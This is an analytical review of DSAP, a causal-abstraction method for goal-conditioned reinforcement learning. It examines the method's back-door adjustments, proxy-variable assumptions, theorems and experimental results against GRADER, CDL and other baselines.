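Taken literally, the squared term allows only linear predictions, which would miss the arrow from shape in the supplier example, where a flat grip lifts only cubes and a round grip only spheres. If the robot tries both grips equally often on both shapes, it succeeds half the time with each shape and half the time with each grip. No weighted sum of shape and grip predicts the result, so the best weights are zero. Wang and colleagues say they use neural networks to capture nonlinear relationships, so presumably a network makes the predictions in practice and XW is shorthand.

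### From the graph to an action

An encoder network turns the state into d + 1 rows of features, one for each state variable and one for the action. (The action's row must also come from the state, because the policy hasn't chosen an action yet.) DSAP multiplies these rows by G, and a decoder network turns the result into the abstracted state. For the robot at the table, with a lamp whose switch is out of reach, the correct graph would be:

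| Next value of | Gripper position | Block position | Block shape | Lamp | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the multiplication, the row for the block's position contains the sum of the features for the gripper, block position, shape and action, and the lamp's features can't enter it. This keeps out information about the lamp only if the encoder computes each row from its own variable. If the encoder mixes the variables first, information about the lamp can get into any row.

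Wang and colleagues want this step to filter out variables that have no causal connection to the action or the other variables, such as a black block that the robot can't move. But the lamp still has its own row in the table above, because its current state predicts its next state. The multiplication removes a variable completely only if its column is all zeros. *Causal Dynamics Learning*, the paper that introduced CDL, assumes that every variable has an arrow to itself, and its method drops irrelevant variables in a separate step.

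To approximate the sum over graphs, DSAP samples K graphs and averages the resulting abstracted states:

s_ab = (1/K) Σ_k F(s, G_k),

where F stands for the encoder, the multiplication and the decoder. If seven of ten sampled graphs have an arrow from shape to position and the decoder is linear, shape contributes to that row at 70% of its full strength. The average therefore reflects uncertainty about which graph is right.

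The policy receives the abstracted state, the graph and the goal, a = π(s_ab, G, g). DSAP also averages its output over M samples, and the equation appears in print as

a = (1/M) Σ_m π(s_ab,m, G_m, g_m).

The goal has an index m here too, but g_m is probably the current goal every time, and only the graphs and abstracted states vary. If the index instead meant M different goals, the robot would average the actions that suit each of them. For example, if it should steer left (−1) for the red tray and right (+1) for the blue one, the average is 0, so it would drive between the trays whichever one is the goal. This reading matches the formula for P(a | do(s_ab)), which contains no goal, but it doesn't fit the purpose of a goal-conditioned policy and would make DSAP's reported success rate of 92.8% on a reaching task hard to explain.

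### Which paths the adjustments block

In the diagram before the remedy, the state is the only variable with an arrow into s_ab. The path s ← z → g → a ← s_ab is blocked already, because two arrows meet at a. There is thus no confounding between s and s_ab, and P(s_ab | do(s)) equals P(s_ab | s). Adding G creates a back-door path,

s ← z → g → G → s_ab.

Holding G fixed blocks this path, so the equation for P(s_ab | do(s)) is correct in the new diagram. But the bias this adjustment removes exists only because DSAP made the abstraction depend on G.

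For the effect of s_ab on the action, Wang and colleagues consider the path s_ab ← G ← g → a, which holding G fixed also blocks. They don't mention another back-door path in their diagram:

s_ab ← s ← z → g → a.

The original link between state and goal runs along this path. G isn't on the path, so averaging over G leaves it open. Holding the goal fixed would block both paths, and the policy already receives the goal.

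### A unique graph, if every common cause is recorded

According to Theorem 1 in *DSAP*, the data determine a unique graph if the agent observes all state variables and the action at all times, and if the Markov and faithfulness conditions hold. The Markov condition means that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything it doesn't influence. Faithfulness, roughly the reverse, means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, so every arrow produces a dependence in the data. Correlation alone doesn't show which way an arrow points, but the order of the time steps does, because a later variable can't influence an earlier one.

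Once the agent has found the unique graph, P(G) is 1 for that graph and 0 for all others. Each sum in the adjustment equations then has a single nonzero term, and the K samples are identical.

It is also unclear how a hidden z fits the assumption that the agent observes all state variables. Ding and colleagues, whose 2022 method uses the same kind of graph, state explicitly that the data must include every common cause of the measured variables. Whether DSAP's theorem applies depends on what z is:

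| What z is | Do the assumptions hold? | Does the true graph vary with z? |
|---|---|---|
| The block's shape, recorded as part of the state | Yes, if shape varies in training | No |
| The block's shape, not recorded | No | No, but the learned graph may contain false arrows |
| A supplier who influences only the starting scene and the goal | Yes | No |

Shape isn't hidden from the policy if it is part of the recorded state. But if every training block is a cube, the faithfulness assumption fails, and DSAP, like CDL, can't find the causal edge from shape.

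When an object's shape isn't recorded, a learned graph can contain arrows that don't represent causal effects. With the earlier success rates for pinching and equal numbers of cubes and spheres, a second pinch of the same object succeeds 77% of the time after a success, but only 28% of the time after a slip. The first result predicts the second, although changing the record of the first would not affect the second. A method that looks for predictive variables would draw an arrow between them. That arrow might help the robot, because a slip is evidence of a sphere, but the graph would not be the causal one that the theorem describes.

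The theorem applies in the supplier example. A supplier who only chooses blocks and trays does not affect how a block moves, so the transition data need not include the supplier, and the transition graph contains no information about which supplier sent the order.

### Which new goals the abstraction covers

Theorem 2 states that, once DSAP has found the right graph, the abstracted state contains all the information about the causal ancestors of the reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that the abstraction will work for any new reward whose ancestors are among those of the old reward, and that changes in other variables won't affect it.

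Suppose the robot has trained on goals that specify only the block's position.

| Change | Does Theorem 2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The same block at a new position | Yes, because the reward has the same ancestors |
| New wallpaper | Yes, because wallpaper is not an ancestor |
| A sphere, when both shapes occurred in training | Yes, because shape is among the ancestors |
| A sphere, when training had only cubes | No, because the agent can't find the arrow from shape |
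| The goal "lamp on" | No, because the lamp is a new ancestor |
| More friction on the table | No, because the rule for moving the block changes |

DSAP may handle the lamp better than the theorem guarantees. Its graph covers transitions and has no node for the reward, so the choice of training goals doesn't directly determine which variables it keeps. If the robot can reach the switch, the graph has an arrow from the action to the lamp, so the lamp stays in the abstraction. Wang, Xiao and colleagues made the same argument for CDL.

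*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* requires changes between environments to fall outside the reward's ancestors. This condition excludes friction, so Theorem 2 doesn't appear to cover DSAP's wiping test.

Theorem 2 also conflicts with the reward that Wang and colleagues define. That reward requires the whole state to equal the goal, so every state variable is a direct cause of it, and the abstraction could not drop even the position of the black block.

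### Better policies and data nearer the goals

Theorem 3 links the quality of the policy to the data it collects. Like the bisimulation metric, it uses the Wasserstein distance between distributions. Let V be the policy's value, and let ε be an upper limit on the distance between the distributions of visited states and abstracted states. For long episodes, the theorem's bound is approximately

distance between visited states and goals ≤ 1 + ε − (1 − γ)·V.

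(1 − γ)·V is the share of time the agent spends at the goal, with later steps counting for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal after five steps and stays there has V = 5.9, so the bound is 0.41 + ε. If it needs 20 steps, V is 1.2 and the bound is 0.88 + ε. An agent with a better policy spends more time at the goal, so more of its data come from there. This can help with learning the graph, because some arrows appear only late in a task. For example, a robot that never gets the key to the door can't find out that the key opens it.

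The bound makes sense only if no two states are more than 1 apart. A robot that always stays ten metres from its goal has V = 0, and its distance exceeds the bound of 1 + ε unless distances are rescaled. An earlier version by Ding and colleagues avoids this problem by using total variation, which measures the difference between two distributions and never exceeds 1.

The choice of distance can also change the conclusion. In *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021) measured distance by the expected number of steps to the goal. Suppose one policy always takes 10 steps, while another takes either 1 or 21 with equal probability. If reaching the goal earns a single reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, their values are 0.35 and 0.50. The variable policy has the higher value, but it takes 11 steps on average, and the states it visits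 are further from the goal by this measure. Durugkar and colleagues proved that their distance increases with the expected number of steps and, when two policies have the same expected number, is greater for the one whose number of steps varies more.

All these results apply to the goals the agent trains on. Theorem 3 does not limit how far the goals in a later test can be from the agent's data, so it does not bound the generalisation gap.

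### When cubes and spheres share a graph

For G to stand in for z, it has to change when z does. Wang and colleagues argue that G changes with z because the properties of the goal object affect the dynamics. But a graph records only which variables influence which others, and the table of ones and zeros above is the same for cubes and spheres. Cubes and spheres differ in the function that connects these variables, which determines what a given grip does to a given shape.

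In the supplier example, the effect of adjusting for G is easy to calculate. When colour and shape always match and the robot chooses its grip by colour, P(flat grip | cube) is 1 in the records, but P(flat grip | do(cube)) is 0.5. Suppose the abstracted state contains the shape. Because every order has the same graph G*, the DSAP formula gives

P(flat grip | cube, G*) · P(G*) = 1 × 1 = 1.

This is the recorded probability with nothing removed. Giving the policy G* as an input doesn't help either, because G* is constant and so can't distinguish one order from another.

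The weights in the learned matrix could differ between shapes even though the arrows don't. If shape isn't recorded and the robot estimates separate matrices for cubes and spheres, the weight from a flat grip to a successful lift is positive for cubes and negative for spheres, so it would reveal the shape. But DSAP's loss fits one matrix to all n transitions, and the two weights cancel when there are equal numbers of each shape. To estimate the weight for an unfamiliar block, the robot would have to try lifting it first.

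Some hidden variables switch arrows in the causal graph on and off. Suppose a robot with a magnetic gripper handles steel and wooden blocks that are all painted alike. The magnet's current influences the position of a steel block but not of a wooden one. If the robot tested each block briefly and estimated a separate graph for it, it would learn the block's material and could then decide whether to use the magnet. A single graph estimated from pooled data would include an arrow from the magnet if any of the blocks were steel, but would not show which ones. A lock on a door and a switch that works a different lamp in each room are similar cases.

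### What causal inference requires of a proxy

Even a proxy that varies with the hidden variable doesn't remove all confounding by itself. In the log of 1,000 lifting attempts, operators used firm grips mostly on heavy objects, so the recorded firm grips succeeded 66% of the time, although firm grips would succeed on 75% of all objects. Suppose the log omits weight, but a bystander has noted whether each object looked heavy. The bystander is right about 80% of heavy objects and 80% of light ones, regardless of the grip or the result.

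| Bystander's note | Objects | Firm grips | Successes with a firm grip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 500 | 340 | 210 | 62% |
| Light | 500 | 160 | 120 | 75% |

Adjusting for the note gives 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 68%, which removes only about a quarter of the bias. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, explains that adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves the back-door path open, even with more data.

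Pearl also shows how to recover the right answer if the error rates are known. Let H and L be the true numbers of heavy and light objects that received a firm grip. Then

H + L = 500, and 0.8H + 0.2L = 340.

The solution is H = 400 and L = 100. The same calculation for the successes gives 240 and 90, so the success rates are 60% and 90%, and adjusting for weight gives 75%. The correction needs the right error rates. If the analyst assumes that the bystander is right 90% of the time, the adjusted success rate is 70% instead of 75%.

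| How often the bystander is right | Estimate after adjusting for the note | Estimate after Pearl's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 71% | 75% |
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 66% | Impossible |

At 50%, heavy and light objects receive each label equally often, so the equations can no longer separate H from L. The same happens if the bystander writes "heavy" every time. Both equations then become H + L = 500. A transition graph that is identical for cubes and spheres is a proxy of this kind.

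Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which proxies can recover a causal effect without a separate study of the proxies' errors. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, weakened these conditions. Their method needs two proxies with independent errors, but the error rates can be unknown.

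Suppose a second bystander, also right 80% of the time, makes independent notes. Miao and colleagues' formula still averages the 62% and 75% from the table above, but uses the second bystander's notes to choose the weights. The weight on the 62% is

[P(B) − P(B | firm, A light)] / [P(B | firm, A heavy) − P(B | firm, A light)],

where B means that the second bystander noted "heavy", and "A heavy" and "A light" are the first bystander's notes. With the numbers in this example, the weight is (0.50 − 0.50) / (0.76 − 0.50) = 0. All the weight therefore goes to the 75%, which is the right answer. The reason is that the firm grips labelled "light" by the first bystander happened to involve 80 heavy and 80 light objects, the same mixture as in the whole log. The second set of notes makes this visible, because it labels half of them heavy, just as it does in the log as a whole.

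The formula fails when the denominator is zero, which happens if either bystander's notes carry no information about weight. Miao and colleagues also require each proxy to have at least as many possible values as the hidden variable. G meets this requirement, since the table robot's four state variables and one action allow 2²⁰ different graphs, about a million. The obstacle for G is that every shape has the same graph.

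*Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Researchers comparing health problems after a new vaccine had to adjust for how readily people seek medical care, which nobody had measured. They used visits for ringworm as one proxy and visits for injuries as the other. Readiness to seek care should be the only link between ringworm and the outcome, and between injuries and the choice of vaccine.

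In general, one proxy may influence the treatment but not the outcome, and the other may do the reverse. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) uses a stricter definition, in which a proxy is an effect of the hidden variable and has no causal connection with the treatment or the outcome. In DSAP's lower equation, s_ab is the treatment and the action is the outcome. G is an input to both, so it cannot fill either proxy role, and there is no second proxy.

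Wang and colleagues don't use these correction formulas. They argue that G lies on the back-door paths and blocks them. That argument would work if G lay on every back-door path, but G is not on the path through s, z and g. To deal with that path, they would need one of the other methods, which require information about z.

These methods also need overlap. Ringlein and colleagues explain that this condition extends to the hidden variable, so every treatment must have some chance of occurring at each level of that variable.

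A proxy that varies with the hidden confounder can be useful even in a simple method. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a policy learned from recorded data and received both the state and a noisy signal correlated with the confounder. It earned about 65% more reward than a policy that ignored the signal. The signal let the policy adapt to the hidden variable in each situation, which a constant graph would not allow.

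*Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims at P(a | do(s)) and has a similar difficulty replacing the missing information. Its method trains a network to reconstruct the previous state and action from the current state, then adjusts for the reconstruction. The reconstruction changes from state to state, but because it is computed from the current state, it can't add any information about a hidden confounder beyond what that state already contains.

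### The graph as a constraint on the abstraction

G may still help an agent generalise, though not through adjustment. DSAP learns its graph from transitions, as CDL does, so the tray's colour can't replace shape in it. If the robot sometimes uses the wrong grip and the learning method can represent how grip and shape combine, the graph will contain an arrow from shape to position. The abstraction then includes the shape features whether or not the training rewards favoured them.

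The missing arrows can help too. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with two doors. A model that predicts each variable from all the others may use the angle of door B to predict door A, and predict wrongly when door B is at an angle that didn't occur in training. A model with the correct graph doesn't use door B for that prediction. In their experiments, CDL's predictions remained about as accurate in unfamiliar states, while the accuracy of models without a graph fell by 60 to 90% in some of the complex environments. Too little variety in the training data is enough to cause this problem, even without a hidden common cause.

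*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph in this way, but not as a proxy for the hidden variable. In its model, a hidden variable influences several parts of the next state, as human activity influences traffic while the sun determines the brightness of the road. The method prepares the agent for the worst distribution of that variable instead of trying to infer its value. The project page describes an encoder and decoder with a matrix of ones and zeros between them, much like DSAP's. The matrix controls which features the model can combine to predict the next state and the reward.

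This kind of constraint acts on the abstraction but doesn't control which inputs the policy relies on. In the supplier example, DSAP's policy would receive the block's shape through s_ab and the tray's colour through g. If shape and colour usually match in training, the policy may still learn to choose the grip by colour. The robot would then use a flat grip on a sphere when the order named the red tray, even though the graph had preserved the information about shape.

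## How well do the experiments support the explanation?

The most direct test of a broken link between state and goal predates DSAP. Ding and colleagues built it for GRADER ("generalizing by discovering"), a 2022 method that Wang and colleagues later used as a baseline.

### How GRADER works

GRADER treats the transition graph G as a latent variable, which means that the agent has to infer it because no sensor records it. It looks for a graph, a model of the environment and a way of acting that together make successful runs likely. Up to a constant, it maximises

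E[ Σ log p(next s | s, a, G) + Σ log π(a | s, g, G) ] − KL(q ‖ p).

The sums run over the steps of an attempt. KL measures how far the learned distribution over graphs, q, is from a prior distribution, p. Ding and colleagues show that this term amounts to a fixed penalty of log((1 − ε)/ε) per arrow, where ε is the prior probability that any given arrow exists. With ε = 0.1 the penalty is 2.2, so an arrow is worth keeping only if it makes the recorded transitions at least nine times as likely.

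GRADER uses a statistical test of independence to decide whether to draw each arrow. Suppose an agent tries to open a door 50 times with the key and succeeds 40 times, then tries 50 times without the key and never succeeds. The chi-square statistic compares these counts with those expected if the key made no difference. Here it is 67, well above GRADER's threshold of about 6.6, so GRADER draws an arrow from the key to the door. Ten attempts in total, in the same proportions, would give 6.7, which is just above the threshold, though the test is unreliable with so few attempts. The printed procedure for discrete variables tests only two variables at a time. Followed literally, it would also draw arrows between variables that only share a cause, so the implementation presumably holds the other variables fixed.

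GRADER then trains a small network for each variable, with only that variable's parents in the graph as input. To choose an action, it samples random action sequences (100 sequences of ten steps in the door task), predicts where each would lead, and carries out the first action of the best one. It uses the goal only to score the predicted results. GRADER therefore has no policy network that could learn to choose a grip by the tray's colour, and a misleading correlation can do harm only through the model of the environment.

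GRADER provides the clearest evidence about broken correlations, but it also assumes that its transition data contain no hidden confounders, so it does not correct for them.

### A key and a door in the same row

Ding and colleagues tested three environments under conditions they call "spuriousness", in which the training goals have a regularity that the test goals lack.

| Environment | Regularity in training | Test | What the regularity connects |
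|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock: fetch a key and open a door | Key and door are in the same row | Positions are independent | The key's position and the door's |
| Stack: build a stack to match given shapes and colours | Each shape always has the same colour | Shapes and colours are independent | Two parts of the goal |
| Crash: bring about a collision between a car and a pedestrian | The starting distance is constant | The distance varies | Nothing, because the distance never varies |

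Crash is meant to find dangerous traffic situations, so the agent controls the pedestrian and the other cars. Only Unlock comes close to the link in the DSAP diagram, because the key is part of the starting scene and the door determines what the agent must achieve. Unlock also produced by far the largest failures. The scores below are test rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, with spreads.

| Method | Key and door in the same row | Independent positions |
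|---|---|---|
| PETS, which plans with several ordinary prediction networks | 59.5 ± 7.2 | 20.6 ± 5.9 |
| ICIL, which looks for features that stay valid across environments | 67.1 ± 11.6 | 15.9 ± 4.7 |
| GRADER with every possible arrow (the "full graph") | 63.8 ± 9.2 | 18.3 ± 7.4 |
| ICIN, which receives the true graph | 31.7 ± 9.6 | 32.7 ± 8.6 |
| GRADER | 64.2 ± 9.1 | 61.4 ± 4.4 |

The most informative comparison is between GRADER and its full-graph version, because both use the same planner and the same kind of model. They score almost equally while the correlation holds. When it breaks, the full-graph version loses 45.5 points and GRADER loses 2.8, so the arrows that GRADER left out must account for most of the full-graph version's failure. Ding and colleagues also trained agents with fixed graphs between the correct one and the full one, and agents scored higher the closer their graph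 was to the correct one.

*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the Unlock environment as a 6 × 6 grid. If the test draws the key's row and the door's row independently, they match in about one layout in six. If the full-graph agent still succeeds in 63.8% of those layouts, they contribute 10.6 percentage points of its 18.3% test success rate. The other 7.7 points would then come from success in only about 9% of the layouts where the rows differ. The agent seems to have learned very little that works in those layouts.

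This is good evidence that a correlation in training can ruin transfer, even when all the variables involved are recorded. It doesn't separate the effect of the correlation from that of covariate shift, because every layout with different rows is also new to the agent. The ICIN result shows that having the right graph isn't enough for good performance. ICIN performed no worse when the correlation broke, but it performed poorly from the start, which Ding and colleagues attribute to a policy that can't use the graph efficiently.

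The drops in Stack were smaller. PETS fell from 97.2 to 77.7, ICIL from 93.7 to 81.2 and the full graph from 92.9 to 86.0, while GRADER rose from 95.6 to 97.6. The true graph for this task has only seven nodes, and even data from random actions were enough to find it.

Another set of tests kept the correlations the same but increased the number of things in each task. For example, there were two doors to open instead of one, up to five objects to stack instead of two, or two pedestrians instead of one.

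| Environment | Full graph: original, broken regularity, more subgoals | GRADER: original, broken regularity, more subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 92.9, 86.0, 75.7 | 95.6, 97.6, 93.7 |
| Unlock | 63.8, 18.3, 53.7 | 64.2, 61.4, 82.1 |
| Crash | 69.8, 52.6, 42.0 | 91.5, 84.3, 84.7 |

In Stack and Crash, adding subgoals hurt the full-graph agent's performance more than breaking the regularity did. A sparse, correct graph helped in both cases, so an improvement from using one doesn't show whether a misleading correlation was the problem.

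Ding and colleagues ran a similar test in Chemistry, a simulated puzzle in which changing the colour of one node also changes others according to a hidden causal graph. All the nodes had the same target colour in training and random target colours in the test. With a chain-shaped graph, GRADER succeeded in 82.3% of attempts and the full-graph version in 52.9%. These figures can't be compared with those for unchanged goals, because the unchanged task had ten nodes and the changed one had five. PETS, for instance, scored 0.6% on the unchanged task with one type of graph and 87.2% on the changed task, which was meant to be harder.

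### What the DSAP tests change

Wang and colleagues also use Chemistry, with five nodes that can change colour and two fixed ones as distractors. They change the colours of different nodes to introduce a spurious relationship. In their learning curves, DSAP is ahead of all the baselines for every type of graph, by a wider margin after the change than before it.

Their other tests use robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. In Lift, a sphere replaces the cube. In Wipe, the table has more friction. In Stack, the two goal blocks have new shapes and colours, and there is also a black block that the robot can't move. The researchers describe no such change for Reach, Pick and Match, which use the same simulator. The results table gives the percentage of successful attempts over ten random seeds.

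| Task | DSAP | GRADER | ICIN | CBM | CDL | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.6 ± 8.6 | 88.9 ± 13.2 | 90.1 ± 7.4 | 81.5 ± 10.8 | 77.6 ± 12.9 | 61.2 ± 11.3 |
| Wipe | 96.9 ± 9.3 | 81.6 ± 9.1 | 78.4 ± 13.5 | 69.9 ± 10.1 | 62.7 ± 10.0 | 51.7 ± 11.2 |
| Stack | 89.9 ± 11.3 | 86.9 ± 8.8 | 61.5 ± 13.0 | 65.8 ± 12.3 | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 42.8 ± 12.5 |
| Reach | 92.8 ± 6.7 | 83.6 ± 9.6 | 72.9 ± 13.5 | 88.6 ± 12.6 | 94.8 ± 4.4 | 85.9 ± 11.3 |
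| Pick | 91.8 ± 6.9 | 65.5 ± 11.2 | 68.6 ± 16.7 | 87.6 ± 11.8 | 81.3 ± 7.9 | 80.1 ± 12.4 |
| Match | 85.4 ± 7.6 | 51.6 ± 12.3 | 52.7 ± 14.5 | 70.4 ± 11.5 | 71.6 ± 6.8 | 69.8 ± 13.5 |

The spreads are presumably standard deviations across seeds, as in the learning curves. For example, nine runs at 100% and one at 69% would produce DSAP's 96.9 ± 9.3 on Wipe. With ten runs per method and spreads of about 10 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points. DSAP's leads over ICIN (4.5 points) and GRADER (5.7) on Lift, and over GRADER on Stack (3.0), could therefore easily be due to chance. Its 15.3-point lead over GRADER on Wipe is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

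DSAP is clearly ahead on only one of these three further tasks, Match, although Wang and colleagues write that it performs best across them. CDL's lead on Reach, 94.8% against DSAP's 92.8%, is also within the noise, as is DSAP's lead over CBM on Pick.

The explanation doesn't easily account for DSAP's clear win on Wipe. Friction affects how the arm moves across the table, but the goal is a clean table whether the surface is rough or smooth, so friction doesn't appear to be a common cause of state and goal. Of the three changed tasks, Wipe fits DSAP's diagram least well, yet it is where DSAP has its largest advantage over GRADER.

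Lift fits the diagram better, since shape is part of both the scene and the goal, but an ordinary lack of training on spheres would also cause this failure. In Stack, three things change at once, and any of them could cause a method to fail.

The table also lacks success rates for the original cube, the smoother table and the original blocks, so readers cannot calculate a generalisation gap for these tasks. For example, an agent that lifts 70% of spheres may have lifted 95% of cubes, or only 72%.

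### What removing parts of DSAP shows

Wang and colleagues also tested DSAP without its abstraction and with a wrong graph. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Complete DSAP | With a wrong graph | Without abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.6 ± 8.6 | 77.4 ± 9.5 | 69.6 ± 11.3 |
| Wipe | 96.9 ± 9.3 | 75.6 ± 11.2 | 71.8 ± 11.2 |
| Stack | 89.9 ± 11.3 | 81.3 ± 4.6 | 58.3 ± 13.6 |
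| Reach | 92.8 ± 6.7 | 74.5 ± 8.4 | 71.9 ± 12.4 |
| Pick | 91.8 ± 6.9 | 64.7 ± 13.4 | 61.8 ± 12.1 |
| Match | 85.4 ± 7.6 | 59.5 ± 11.6 | 50.9 ± 10.6 |

DSAP does much worse on all six tasks without its abstraction. If the abstraction worked mainly by reducing confounding, removing the abstraction should hurt performance most where the researchers changed the supposed confounder. The average drops in performance don't show that pattern.

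| Change to DSAP | Average loss on Lift, Wipe and Stack | Average loss on Reach, Pick and Match |
|---|---|---|
| Without abstraction | 27 points | 28 points |
| With a wrong graph | 16 points | 24 points |

The abstraction appears to help about as much when shapes and friction stay the same as when either changes, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty. The abstraction may simply make learning easier. Removing it also removes the encoder and decoder networks, which changes both how much the agent can compute and which information reaches the policy.

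The version with a wrong graph keeps those networks but trains them with a fixed, deliberately incorrect graph, which isolates the effect of the graph's content much better. The wrong graph lowers performance by 17 points on Lift and 21 on Wipe, so the arrows clearly matter. On Stack it lowers performance by 9 points, and DSAP with a wrong graph still beats every baseline except GRADER.

On Stack, DSAP leads CDL by 30 points, and still leads by 21 when DSAP's graph is wrong. On Wipe, a wrong graph cuts the lead from 34 points to 13, and on Lift it eliminates the lead. Some of the advantage on Stack and Wipe must therefore come from other differences between the two methods, such as how they choose actions.

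The comparison with the other abstraction methods is more favourable to DSAP. It leads CDL by an average of 27 points on the three changed tasks and 7 on the other three, and it leads CBM by 21 and 8. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of CDL and CBM to confounding. Their results suggest that DSAP copes better with change than either method, but comparing whole methods can't show that back-door adjustment is the reason. GRADER, which doesn't use this adjustment, also beats CDL on all three changed tasks but loses to it on the other three.

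### Two methods of finding the graph, and opposite conclusions

Wang and colleagues argue that DSAP generalises better partly because it finds more accurate graphs. DSAP adjusts all possible arrows together to improve an overall score, whereas GRADER and CDL test arrows separately. The table shows the percentage of possible arrows that each method correctly classified as present or absent.

| Task | DSAP | CDL | GRADER |
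|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, chain | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Chemistry, collider | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Chemistry, jungle | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Chemistry, full | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Robot manipulation | 93.7 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

In Chemistry, the graph accuracies of DSAP and CDL differ by at most 0.4 points, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference in success. The accuracy differences are bigger for the robot arm, but GRADER has the least accurate graph there and still beats CDL by 11, 19 and 27 points on Lift, Wipe and Stack. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when few arrows exist, because a graph with no arrows is 90% accurate if one possible arrow in ten is real.

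Ding and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the two approaches. They compared GRADER's independence tests with a version of GRADER that optimises a score, also in Chemistry. With a chain-shaped graph, the tests got 2.8 arrows wrong on average and the score-based search got 14 wrong. Their accuracies were 99% and 88% respectively.

GRADER's tests were about equally accurate in both studies, so the disagreement comes from the score-based search, whose accuracy rose from roughly 90% in Ding and colleagues' study to nearly 100% in *DSAP*. One likely reason is the amount of data. Ding and colleagues point out that gradient-based searches need many examples to converge and that an agent has few at the start of training, whereas a test can detect a strong dependence after a handful of attempts. Another is that the puzzle in *DSAP* is smaller, with seven nodes instead of ten and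 so about half as many possible arrows. Each team also developed one approach and used the other as a baseline, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully.

Wang and colleagues offer a different reason, that neural networks capture nonlinear relationships which independence tests miss. This is doubtful, because the chi-square test doesn't assume a linear relationship, and the decision trees GRADER uses for continuous variables can also represent nonlinear ones. The CDL method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues uses neural networks to decide whether one variable helps to predict another.

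*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) tested its own method with both kinds of search. The version with independence tests earned the highest reward in chemical, physical and manipulation tasks, and the score-based version did about as well as CDL. The better choice probably depends on the task and the amount of data.

### Later comparisons of GRADER and CDL

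Other researchers compared GRADER and CDL before DSAP appeared, so their studies don't include it. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning* (2024) used a version of Chemistry in which the causal graph depends on the situation. When the first node is red, many of the usual influences between nodes disappear. In the test, the first node is always red, and some of the nodes this makes irrelevant have misleading colours.

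| Model | Reward in training | Reward with two misleading nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| CDL | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| GRADER | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| A model that receives the true overall graph | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| The paper's own method, with a graph for each situation | 19.3 | 15.3 |

These are averages over eight runs. CDL and GRADER are practically tied, and both lose about half of their reward. The model with the true graph does no better, because the overall graph contains every arrow that is ever active, including those from the misleading nodes. The result is similar in a second environment, where a red ball and a red box attract each other but other combinations don't interact. The model with the true overall graph earned 0.95 in the test, and the method with a graph for each situation earned 4.8, though its reward varied greatly between runs (± 3.0).

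This is relevant to DSAP because its loss function fits one graph to all the transitions. Even finding that graph perfectly would not have protected an agent in either test.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, report the same comparison with a new method. Their prediction accuracies and spreads for CDL, GRADER and the true-graph model in the changed situations match the 2024 figures to the second decimal place. These values appear to be reprinted, so they don't count as a replication.

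Lin and colleagues, from the group that developed GRADER, come closer to testing the link that *DSAP* describes. In their version of Lift, the robot must lift a cube of a given colour. Colour is correlated with position in the training data, so a goal that specifies a colour also indicates where the cube is likely to be. The test uses combinations of colour and position absent from the training data. All agents learn from recordings, without practising themselves.

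| Method | Expert recordings: familiar, new combinations | Mediocre recordings: familiar, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | 71.0%, 63.1% | 32.9%, 26.0% |
| MOPO, which uses no causal graph | 82.4%, 72.4% | 39.8%, 31.9% |
| BECAUSE, which learns a causal representation | 92.8%, 93.7% | 59.5%, 32.3% |

CDL loses 7 or 8 points, far less than the full-graph agent lost in Unlock. BECAUSE loses nothing with expert recordings but 27 points with mediocre ones. So the damage from a broken correlation depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

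### The missing experiment

If the hidden-confounder explanation is right, agents trained with a stronger link between state and goal should lose more performance when that link breaks. Ding and colleagues compared only a perfect link with no link, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure the strength of any link. Neither team gave an agent access to the hidden variable.

Lin and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation directly. They increased the number of confounders in their environments up to eightfold, and the advantage of BECAUSE over MOPO grew. But adding confounders makes the scene more complicated, which could harm MOPO even if the link between state and goal is no stronger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the frequency of counterexamples in their mazes, but they were studying agents that pursue the wrong goal and didn't test a causal graph as a remedy.

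The supplier example would make a suitable experiment. The training orders would include equal numbers of cubes and spheres, and equal numbers of red and blue trays, with a hidden supplier linking shape to colour. Researchers would train a separate agent with shape and colour matching in 50%, 75%, 95%, 99% or 100% of orders, then test every agent on orders in which shape and colour are independent.

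| Agent | What its result would show |
|---|---|
| An ordinary goal-conditioned agent | Whether the gap grows with the strength of the link |
| The same agent with the supplier as an extra input | Whether the missing information was the problem |
| DSAP with its learned graph | How much of the loss DSAP recovers |
| DSAP averaging over suppliers instead of graphs | How much the adjustment recovers when z is available |
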